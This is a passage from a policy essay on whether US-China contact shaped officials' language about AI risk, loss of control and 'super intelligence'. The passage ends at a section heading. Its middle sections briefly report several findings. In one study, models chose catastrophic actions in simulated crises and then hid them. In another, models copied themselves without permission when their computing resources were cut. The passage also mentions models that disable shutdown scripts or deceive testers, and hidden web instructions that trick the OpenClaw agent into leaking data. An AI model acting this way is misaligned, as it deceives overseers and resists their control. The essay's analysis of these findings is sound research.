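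An anonymous essay in ChinaTalk explains why such lectures seldom bring leaders anything new. Party staff choose the expert and fit the lecture to the leader's priorities. One professor said he had prepared for more than three months for a session in 2013, and a lecturer may rehearse three times. If Zheng did warn the Politburo about loss of control, Xi's staff had probably approved the warning beforehand, after someone had convinced them.

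Zheng made his career mainly in China. He earned his doctorate in Japan in the early 1980s, and in 1986 he and his former supervisor founded an AI institute, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. He specializes in computer vision. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the session, Helen Toner of CSET interpreted the choice of speaker as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest systems. The official summary did not mention large language models or AGI.

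Three months later, Zheng told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was showing an ability to improve itself. Once it ran its own training, he said, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI, whose staff attended the conference, knew of no earlier public remarks by him on the risks of the most advanced systems. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in private, or he may have taken up the subject after April. His briefing drew on domestic expertise. Nobody has shown where his warning came from, and by 2025 he could have found the idea in many papers.

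Xi said that day that AI could be a public good that benefits humanity. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the wording may have come from the phrase "global public good" in the statement that the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk's essayist thinks this is plausible but gives two reasons for doubt. Xi said "international" (国际), not "global" (全球), a difference lost in Xinhua's English version. He was also talking about sharing the benefits of AI, while the scientists meant that everyone gains when somebody makes AI safer. Xi had also promised in 2020 to make Chinese Covid vaccines a global public good, so his speechwriters could have known the expression before the Venice statement.

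Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is a better candidate for a change caused by the talks. Two months earlier in Paris, CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had circulated documents proposing "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten humanity. ChinaTalk's essayist thinks Xi's words echo those documents. But Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina, point to similar mechanisms in China's 2021 ethics guidelines and its February 2025 emergency plan.

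Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, connects all of these texts. He introduced CnAISDA in Paris and joined the scientists in Venice. He has also lectured the Politburo three times, most recently in 2019, on emergency management. If any idea from the unofficial dialogues reached Xi, Xue is the person most likely to have conveyed it, although emergency management was his subject long before he met Bengio's colleagues to discuss AI.

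### Hinton's two conversations

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known people warning that AI could escape human control. On 24 July 2025, he, Andrew Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Hinton then met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. These meetings are probably the most direct documented contact between senior Chinese officials and a foreigner who believes humans could lose control of AI.

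We know little about what anyone learned. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) quotes Chen mainly on AI's importance to the city. In a fuller account, he hoped for a "beneficial, safe, and fair" future, but Xi had used that wording in April, so Chen did not pick it up at the meeting. According to the ministry's summary, Hinton said that AI "must remain under human control", which was already the Chinese government's position. Neither summary names a particular risk. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, since he spoke about it at length in public that week.

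The dates also give little support to Hinton's case. He arrived three months after the Politburo session and two months before TC260 published its second framework, which was probably almost finished by then. Neither Chen nor Long supervises TC260.

Hinton thinks Chinese officials understand the danger well. *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, by Chang and Hsiao, summarises a Financial Times interview in which he praised Chinese leaders for their engineering backgrounds. If he is right, their training partly explains their understanding, and the officials he talked to were ready to agree with him.

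### Scientists with access at home

The Chinese members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety include some of the best-connected experts in the country. Besides Xue, there are Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Yao, to whom Xi has written a personal letter of praise. They meet Checkel's condition, that the speaker belong to the listener's own group, much better than Hinton does.

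However, people who join AI safety dialogues are usually worried about the risks already. Gao Wen, who gave the Politburo's 2018 lecture, co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI in 2021, two years before the first of these dialogues. The state can also influence the experts. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* singles out Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen as unusually vocal on safety. Both headed state-backed laboratories, so their speeches could follow official policy as easily as influence it.

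By 2025, Chinese laboratories were also producing their own evidence. Researchers at two institutions that Yao leads took part in a study that put 12 language models through 14,400 simulated crises, such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them. A team at the Shanghai AI Lab tested whether 21 models would copy themselves without permission in situations such as a cut to their computing resources, and more than half showed some tendency to do so. A Chinese official who distrusted American results could consult the Shanghai lab, much as climate officials could consult their own weather service.

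The clearest traces of foreign thinking in Chinese policy circles come from reading public sources. After TC260 published its first framework, experts at Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, quoted Hinton and the Venice statement when they explained it in a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. A think tank under the industry ministry asked Chinese companies to share how they assess risk, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety policies. Li Yan of CICIR, the institute where Liu Chong works, warned in an interview about losing control of self-learning AI and cited the UN secretary-general's comparison of that risk with pandemics. The Venice statement came out of a meeting, so the dialogues did contribute something, but people in China could read it without having attended.

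Chinese officials have accepted more of the scientists' description of the danger than of their remedy, and the scientists' strongest conclusions have not become policy. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan both backed an international statement against building superintelligence for now. According to an account in Pekingnology, Zeng said at an event hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders that there was still no evidence that anyone could keep such a system safe.

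### China's part in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Xu (2026) reports in the China Daily article *Experts examine AI's potential risks* that more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported the experts who contributed to the second edition. Over 100 people took part. The article does not name China's nominee or identify what that person wrote.

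Information travelled in both directions. The report discussed TC260's second framework and the voluntary safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies. On the Chinese side, CICIR cited the report in May 2026, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommended the report's three groups of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) as an agenda for the official dialogue. The official texts show less sign of the report's influence. TC260 sorts risks by its own scheme and used industry reports as the basis for its 2026 passage on deceptive models.

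The report counts as foreign contact with some Chinese participation, but it is multilateral and mostly written. It shows that Chinese and foreign experts shared a description of the risks that advisers could cite, but it cannot show that a Chinese official learned about loss of control from an American.

### Other reasons to change the wording

Stronger Chinese models may also explain the change. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles with the leaders' view of their country's technology and economy. Leaders who feel behind put growth first, and leaders who feel strong are more willing to worry about control. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with its models in December 2024 and January 2025. ChinaTalk's essayist points out that if staff began planning a study session in January, three months of preparation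 would have brought them to April. But Zhang Jun spoke of a runaway horse in July 2023, when Chinese companies were still trying to match ChatGPT, and the first framework also predates DeepSeek's success. Strong models explain why AI reached the Politburo's agenda better than they explain why anyone there would worry about self-improving systems.

**Incidents with AI agents.** *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy mostly through non-binding documents. The paper counts the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 as an early concrete signal of several of the risks scholars had described. Three agencies issued their policy on agents that May. The closest match in the record between a cause and an official text is the July attack on Hugging Face and TC260's passage, two months later,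 on models that break out of their tests. Chinese officials could read about the attack in the press, and some Chinese engineers may have known more, since Xiao reports that a Chinese open-source model helped to contain it. But incidents in 2026 cannot explain what officials wrote in 2024 and 2025.

Party doctrine has long told officials to pair development with security, and the party applies the same procedures to epidemics, mine accidents and bank failures. This explains the emergency plan, the place of AI under public security, and probably Xi's "early warning and emergency response". In December 2024, the head of an office at a CICIR research centre on national security wrote that AI safety would be a key area of work for five years because the Central Committee had included it in its July decision. The essay covered biological weapons, hacking and the risk of falling behind, but did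 not explicitly discuss loss of control. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 similarly set out procedures for harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Doctrine alone seems to produce documents like these, so it can explain the procedures but not the new concern about loss of control.

China wants a central place in governing AI worldwide, which could also explain the change in its officials' language. It sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit and then a vice premier to the Paris summit in February 2025, where it signed the final statement when the United States and Britain refused. That September, an American official told the UN Security Council that Washington would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, which gave China a chance to look like the responsible power. This motive fits the rising rank of the speakers, but it explains less well why they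 talk about loss of control, because the countries China most wants to attract have other priorities. The published summary of a July 2025 ministerial meeting in Shanghai, attended by more than 30 countries and international organisations, emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI and contained little about safety.

### What each audience heard

If officials talk about loss of control mainly to please foreigners, we would expect them to say less about it at home. Four pairs of statements, with the two in each pair made within a few weeks of each other, allow a rough comparison.

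| When | To foreigners | At home |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Ding at Davos: nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes | Emergency plan: AI is one of many risks to monitor |
| September 2025 | Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the UN: keep AI under human control at all times | TC260's emergency guidelines: nothing on loss of control |
| September 2026 | Xie Feng to *Newsweek*: "guardrails and brakes" | Third framework: models disable shutdown scripts and deceive testers |
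| November 2026 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi to American visitors: more cooperation on AI, less securitisation | *Qiushi*: an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival |

In 2025, foreign audiences heard more about human control than Chinese readers of the emergency documents did, which fits the idea that the language was meant for foreigners. Ma spoke two days after TC260 issued its guidelines. The contrast is imperfect, because TC260's second framework, which did address loss of control, came out the same month. By late 2026, the pattern had reversed. *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), from the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV, reports that Wang's remarks of 13 November concerned trade-offs familiar from the export control dispute, while the party's own journal printed the most alarming passage of the period.

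*Qiushi* is a journal for party members, but its editors know that foreign analysts read it, and they published the article days before a summit with Trump. Still, if the government had only wanted to impress Americans, it would more likely have had its ambassador make the strongest statements.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something the others do not. For each one, the table gives one observation that would strongly support it and one that would count against it.

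| Explanation | Strong evidence for | Evidence against | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks | A Chinese drafter credits a passage to something Americans presented | Most of the change comes while no talks are under way | Only the evidence against |
| Unofficial contact | A participant's memo to officials, with wording that later appears in an official text | Advisers held the same views before they met foreigners | No memo; some evidence against, such as Gao's 2021 paper |
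| Stronger models | Internal papers argue that China can now afford limits | Warnings sharpen while China feels behind | Some evidence against, from 2023 |
| Incidents | An official text describes a recent incident | The same description appears before any incident | Evidence for, in 2026; the general warning is older |
| Party doctrine | New texts reuse procedures from other emergencies | Officials name dangers that fit none of those procedures | Both |
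| Wish to lead | Officials stress loss of control when recruiting countries to Chinese-led bodies | They pass over it there | Evidence against, in July 2025 |
| Foreign audiences | Texts for Chinese readers leave out what diplomats tell foreigners | Texts for Chinese readers go further | Evidence for in 2025, against in late 2026 |

Several explanations can be true together. Doctrine could have supplied the procedures, DeepSeek could have drawn the leaders' attention, and incidents could have provided the examples. Official concern may also have led to some of the contact. After the Central Committee's July 2024 decision, Chinese institutions set up CnAISDA with what an official of the economic planning agency later called government support. Five months after its launch, the network held the conference's first plenary on AI safety, with Hinton and Bengio among the speakers. The party's interest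 in AI safety came before that particular contact and helped create it.

### How much credit contact deserves

Official talks probably did not cause the changes in Chinese language before September 2026. The single day of talks in Geneva could have had a delayed effect if someone from the internet regulator or another agency had taken a new idea home, but there is no public evidence of that. The official dialogue may have influenced the two steps of November 2026, but the only reason to think so is that it came first.

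Unofficial contact probably contributed to the change in Chinese language. The dialogues included Chinese experts who had access to leaders, and they produced statements that those experts could cite. At least one group of commentators used such a statement to explain an official framework. There is moderately good evidence that foreign ideas shaped how Chinese advisers describe AI risk, but hardly any that a meeting changed what a member of the Politburo believes.

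Foreign research and accidents seem to have influenced official Chinese language more than conversations with foreigners did. If every meeting since 2023 had been cancelled but Chinese experts had kept reading the same papers and incident reports, official language in late 2026 would probably be much the same, though it might have changed somewhat later. The cancellations would mostly have hurt people like Xue, who have to persuade officials at home and can answer their objections better after hearing Bengio or Hinton answer them in person.

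## Have American officials changed how they speak about AI risk?

If contact between the two countries changes minds, it should change American minds too. American officials have changed how they speak about AI risk a good deal since 2023, though not steadily in one direction. The Biden administration described both catastrophic misuse and loss of control before it held any official talks on AI with China. In 2025 the Trump administration turned against the word "safety". By September 2026 its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was warning about "uncontrollable agents".

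### What Washington already said in 2023

In July 2023, the White House published voluntary commitments from leading American AI companies. The companies promised to test their models for several dangers, including the ability to copy themselves. That same month, China's UN ambassador compared AI to a runaway horse.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order listed three abilities that would make a model dangerous: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden met Xi at Woodside sixteen days later, so US officials cannot have learned about these dangers from official talks. Scholars from the two countries had been meeting for four years by then and could have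 informed them, but American companies and researchers were already testing for these abilities and are a much likelier source.

Other officials wanted attention for more ordinary harms. In London two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris acknowledged that people call AI-made bioweapons an existential threat. She then asked if it was not also existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

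In a memorandum of October 2024, five months after the Geneva talks, the president directed the government's new AI Safety Institute to test whether AI models could aid cyberattacks, help develop biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The last concern was newer, but no evidence links it to the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegates had mainly wanted to discuss export controls.

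### The turn against "safety"

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, "totally" rejected centralised international control of AI in his speech to the UN Security Council.

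Beijing took the opposite approach. *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes how Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn, after Trump had flown home.

American officials' views on AI risk changed less than their speeches suggest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration still directed CAISI to check the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called for research into how to understand and control AI systems. Counting the word "safety" in American documents from 2025 would make officials look less worried than they were, because those who avoided the word still funded much of the same work.

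### Bessent's dangers

In May 2026, Bessent presented the new talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and added that he did not think the Chinese would be having this discussion if they were ahead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He planned to put "US values" into the best practices and then take those practices to the world. His remarks suggest that he expected the Chinese to learn from the Americans rather than the reverse.

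In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). A week later, four days before he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, he told the news site Axios that the United States was open to discussions on avoiding "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026).

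He became more specific the day after the New York talks, saying on CNBC that he wanted the two sides to agree on what the leading dangers were, "whether it's uncontrollable agents" or hackers outside government. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that he also named biological weapons. He repeated all three dangers in an October interview on *The Axios Show*, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). When the interviewer raised AI executives' fear of losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

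In the spring of 2025, nobody would have expected a senior member of the administration to say that. But Bessent's idea of an uncontrollable agent differs somewhat from the researchers' idea. In the CNBC interview quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, "not a bunch of agents", and that the labs "can slow down anytime they want to". He was treating the attack largely as a question of who should have controlled the agents, whereas researchers who worry about loss of control fear that nobody could regain it. Talking about the agents may also have helped Bessent in a domestic dispute, because he was resisting AI companies' requests for protection from lawsuits. He complained that they put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent while asking the government for immunity.

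Bessent's speech of 10 November, to the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, was milder. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that, besides the exchange of testing methods and the incident channel, he expected the two sides to share ways of keeping human judgment in charge of the technology. Reports of the speech mention neither AI agents nor biological weapons. His audience favoured closer relations with China, and he was leaving for Shenzhen the following week.

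Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as wanting "human judgment firmly in command". The Pentagon was already using the phrase "human judgment" in 2012, when a directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bessent's wording may therefore not reflect Chinese influence, even though it sounds like Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Testing before release was not new either, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute examine new models before public release.

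### Trump in Shenzhen

On 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would "control or stifle" it. In the same passage, quoted in News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully.

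The first half repeats what Kratsios had told the Security Council fourteen months earlier. It does not contradict Bessent, because an agreement between two governments to warn each other about accidents gives no power to an international body. Xi was chairing the meeting and had used the previous year's to promote his new organisation, so the refusal was clearly aimed at that organisation. But Trump's objections went beyond global rules. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that in September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

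Trump's reference to "bad elements" is harder to interpret. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), an AFP report, mentions the phrase alongside infrastructure hacking, bioweapons and out-of-control agents, but Trump named none of them. He could have meant criminals, faulty products or chatbots whose politics he disliked. The admission goes further than Vance did in Paris, but it is too vague to show that Trump holds any particular belief about loss of control.

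### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September, two days before his Washington summit with Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* reports that he hoped the rest of the world's documents would change too. He had disliked the old name since at least July 2025, when he told an AI event that he could not stand the word "artificial" and suggested "genius" instead, according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*.

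After the summit, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it respected the American wording. The ministry's Chinese text, carried on *Qiushi*'s website, calls "super intelligence" the American side's *tifa*, the word for the party's own set phrases. The Hong Kong news site HK01 compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that China's list of eight agreed points still says 人工智能 (artificial intelligence).

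The two governments share the concept of "super intelligence" only if they mean the same thing by it, and it is not clear that Washington means anything new. Trump's order of 29 September says that federal terminology should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and "limitless opportunities", and gives no reason related to risk. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) explains that the order for now applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new words. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, so it includes a program that recommends films.

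Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outdoes people in essentially every field. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan have endorsed something close to a proposal that neither country build superintelligence until somebody can show how to keep it safe. If a Chinese scientist suggests this at the next round, an American official who follows the order will hear a proposal to stop all work on AI. The new name for AI has made the work of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary teams harder.

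Chinese officials were being courteous. They avoided an argument over a name and kept using their own. In Johnston's terms this was not even mimicry, because they did not copy the phrase.

American officials adopted the term "SI" on orders. The day after the New York talks, Bessent spoke of the "USA-China AI Dialogues", but by November he was calling them a dialogue on SI. In between, Trump had signed the order and posted that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", according to News' *Trump calls users of term artificial intelligence the enemy* (2026). Bessent's new vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks, just as the number of provinces that have repeated Xi's sentence is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. Nobody is known to have ordered Bessent to talk about uncontrollable agents, so those words are better evidence of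 his views.

### What came first in 2026

| Possible cause | When | Official words that followed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | Spring | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors (May) | Biden's order named the same dangers in 2023 |
| Agents' attack on Hugging Face | July | "Uncontrollable agents" (September) | Two months' delay |
| AI executives' calls for coordination with China | By mid-September | "Shared risks" (16 September) | The administration rejected their main request |
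| Talks with He Lifeng | 20 September | "Uncontrollable agents" (the next day) | The Americans brought the proposal |

Mythos is the most likely explanation for the May language. The model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and Bessent's Treasury Department was working with the eleven largest American banks to patch them. That gave Bessent a reason to care about hackers with powerful models, whatever he thought of AI safety as a cause. The work began before the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue.

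The attack on Hugging Face and the New York talks both came before Bessent's remark about agents, so timing alone cannot show which prompted it. The remark's content favours the attack, which he discussed in the same interview. The proposal for an alert system also came from the American side, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), so Bessent must have arrived in New York already worried about some kind of incident. The talks may have given him an occasion to put that worry into words, since officials preparing for a meeting have to write down what they fear.

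Pressure from executives seems to have affected what Bessent talked about more than what he was willing to do. Curi and Caputo describe an administration that had "flatly rejected" calls to slow down, citing the race with China. Bessent took up the companies' warnings, including their 10 per cent figure, but handed the responsibility back to them. He did say in the October interview that the government reserved the right to step in if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

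He may also have adapted his language to the diplomatic calendar, since it was still harsh in early September and softened only in the last days before the New York talks. The October interview is some evidence against this, because he repeated his concerns to an American audience two weeks after those talks and more than a month before Shenzhen.

If socialization worked in both directions, some American official should have said by now that a Chinese argument changed his mind. Bessent has described learning only on the Chinese side. In the October interview, he said that the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own open models were. He credited the change partly to an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American's account of what the Chinese learned, and it attributes the change partly to an accident rather than to dialogue.

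### Who remembered Geneva?

Bessent was running a hedge fund when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who led the White House side there, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, were two of the officials who knew most about dangerous models. By the time the administration wanted to talk to Beijing about such models, both were working for Anthropic. The company had quarrelled with the Pentagon, and the White House would not accept one of its former employees as head of CAISI.

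More of the technical work survived than of the diplomacy. CAISI kept testing models under its new name, and the Energy Department continued the classified testing of AI models for nuclear risks that it had begun with Anthropic in 2024. These offices had their own reasons to keep this knowledge, and none of it came from China. Career staff who prepared papers for the Geneva talks may still be in their jobs, but there is no public record of Bessent's team consulting them.

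American officials went back to much of the 2023 vocabulary within about twenty months of abandoning it, with almost none of the same senior people and only one confirmed round of talks. This fits poorly with the view that understanding builds up from meeting to meeting. A new model and a run of accidents seem to have been enough to prompt the return. With more institutional memory, Washington might have proposed an incident channel before the attack on Hugging Face instead of after it.

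What Bessent has learned could be lost in the same way. In the autumn, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. A News lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among its members, but does not mention Bessent.

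## Do the new words show up in what the two governments do?

Officials' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than what they say, because people are less likely to act against their own interests for a reason they don't believe. Suppose Beijing made Chinese companies spend six weeks testing every large model for the ability to evade shutdown before releasing it. Officials who thought loss of control was a fantasy would be unlikely to impose the rule, because it would give American rivals six weeks for no benefit. But they could give a speech about human control as easily as officials who took the risk seriously.

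The belief must also explain the act better than other motives do. Chinese companies already pay for elaborate checks on what their chatbots write, which shows how much officials fear political criticism but not whether they fear losing control of AI. Inaction is harder to interpret, because a frightened government may still do nothing if it expects its rival to do nothing.

### What Chinese rules require

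China's main binding rule, the internet regulator's Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023, before any official US–China talks on AI. Companies whose public models could influence opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists what they must show, including that a model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate and is adequately reliable. The list does not include tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or resist being switched off.

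| Text | Date | Does it bind developers? | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | Not among the listed requirements |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI | April 2025 | No, a recommended standard | 31 kinds of risk, mainly content, fairness and reliability |
| Guidelines for AI emergencies | September 2025 | No, guidance | A brief mention of cyberattacks |
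| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | No new duties | Not mentioned |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | No | Tests for both |
| Standards for AI agents | Drafts in spring 2026 | Not yet | Mainly insecure or misbehaving agents |
| Safety Governance Framework, third version | September 2026 | No, guidance | Describes both |

None of these texts requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release. In June 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies*, written mostly by researchers at Chinese universities, was still urging regulators to introduce such a requirement.

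Article 20 has the highest legal rank of the new texts but requires the least of companies. China added it in the first revision of its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risk. As Concordia AI points out, it belongs to a chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the government will do. Regulators may cite it later to justify stricter rules, but it has not yet placed a burden on anyone.

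The emergency guidelines give a better idea of what their drafters worry about. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, and their example of the most severe level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

### The Safety Benchmark 2.0

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The first version, from 2024, tested for harmful content, resistance to deliberate attacks, and safety in ordinary applications. The new one adds a frontier safety category, which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

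The benchmark is better evidence of concern than a speech, since somebody has to design the tests and a bad result could embarrass Chinese companies. CAICT published it five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have prompted it. No official AI talks had taken place for 21 months, and nothing on record connects the benchmark with an unofficial meeting.

But CAICT has a history of announcing more tests than it publishes. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, though its 2024 design covered more. The categories it announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new benchmark. In the first results, agents that run on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. In the spring it was unclear when CAICT would run and publish the full set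 of tests for deception and loss of control.

CAICT does have some experience assessing misuse. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen coding models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. American laboratories ask a similar question about novices and biological weapons.

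CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the companies, and a poor score does not block a release. Companies are also free to ignore the strictest Chinese proposal, a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Under the framework, a developer adds safeguards when a model reaches a "yellow line" and may need to halt the model's development or release at a "red line". The lines cover hacking, biological threats and loss of control.

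### How officials reacted to OpenClaw

Chinese officials moved much faster on a danger they could see. On 5 February 2026, as the OpenClaw agent was spreading, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were insecure. In mid-March, the national computer emergency team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and trick the agent into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

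TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent. Work was already under way on a national standard for agent security and an industry standard for the protocol that connects agents to other software. In May, three agencies issued a policy on agents that did create duties for developers, but these duties concerned agents misbehaving in ordinary use.

On 20 March, TC260 also set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later, TC260 published six priorities for the year, including agent safety, guardrails, data protection and services that imitate people. None was a test of whether models deceive people or help with weapons. The list covered only the most urgent drafting work, so the group may get to those tests later.

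### Binding rules in America

Washington does not require such tests either, since both CAISI's testing and early access under Trump's order of June 2026 are voluntary.

The binding American rules come from the states. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover help with weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. Developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour reporting limit. An executive order that month sought to curb state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies* notes that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

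Judging by what each has done, California's legislators have shown more concern about loss of control than either national government, and they had no part in the official talks with Beijing.

### Two understandings about weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was narrow and probably easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning to automate that decision.

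The understanding of November 2026 is broader and much less certain. It rests on what Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen summit. Bessent sat beside Trump at the meeting, but VOA reports that no written statement included the agreement. The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, has only Xi's general call for human control of AI and does not mention military use. Udinmwen (2026) noted nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

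Bessent also described it in different ways within one interview. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack by fifty drones that then picked their own targets, the order would satisfy the second wording, but the drones' choices would probably violate the first.

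"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima. An officer given ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

Read strictly, the 2026 understanding would require both armed forces to give something up. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. On 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd's 2026 Epoch Times report, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Neither government is known to have cancelled a weapon or changed an order because of the understanding.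 Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgment in American warfare had not passed.

Even a strict version would be weak evidence that officials worry about loss of control in the sense AI researchers mean. Governments have worried about autonomous weapons for many years, and an official can want a human to approve each strike while thinking that runaway AI is science fiction.

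Trump's account was vaguer. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HK01.

### Chip rules in the same week

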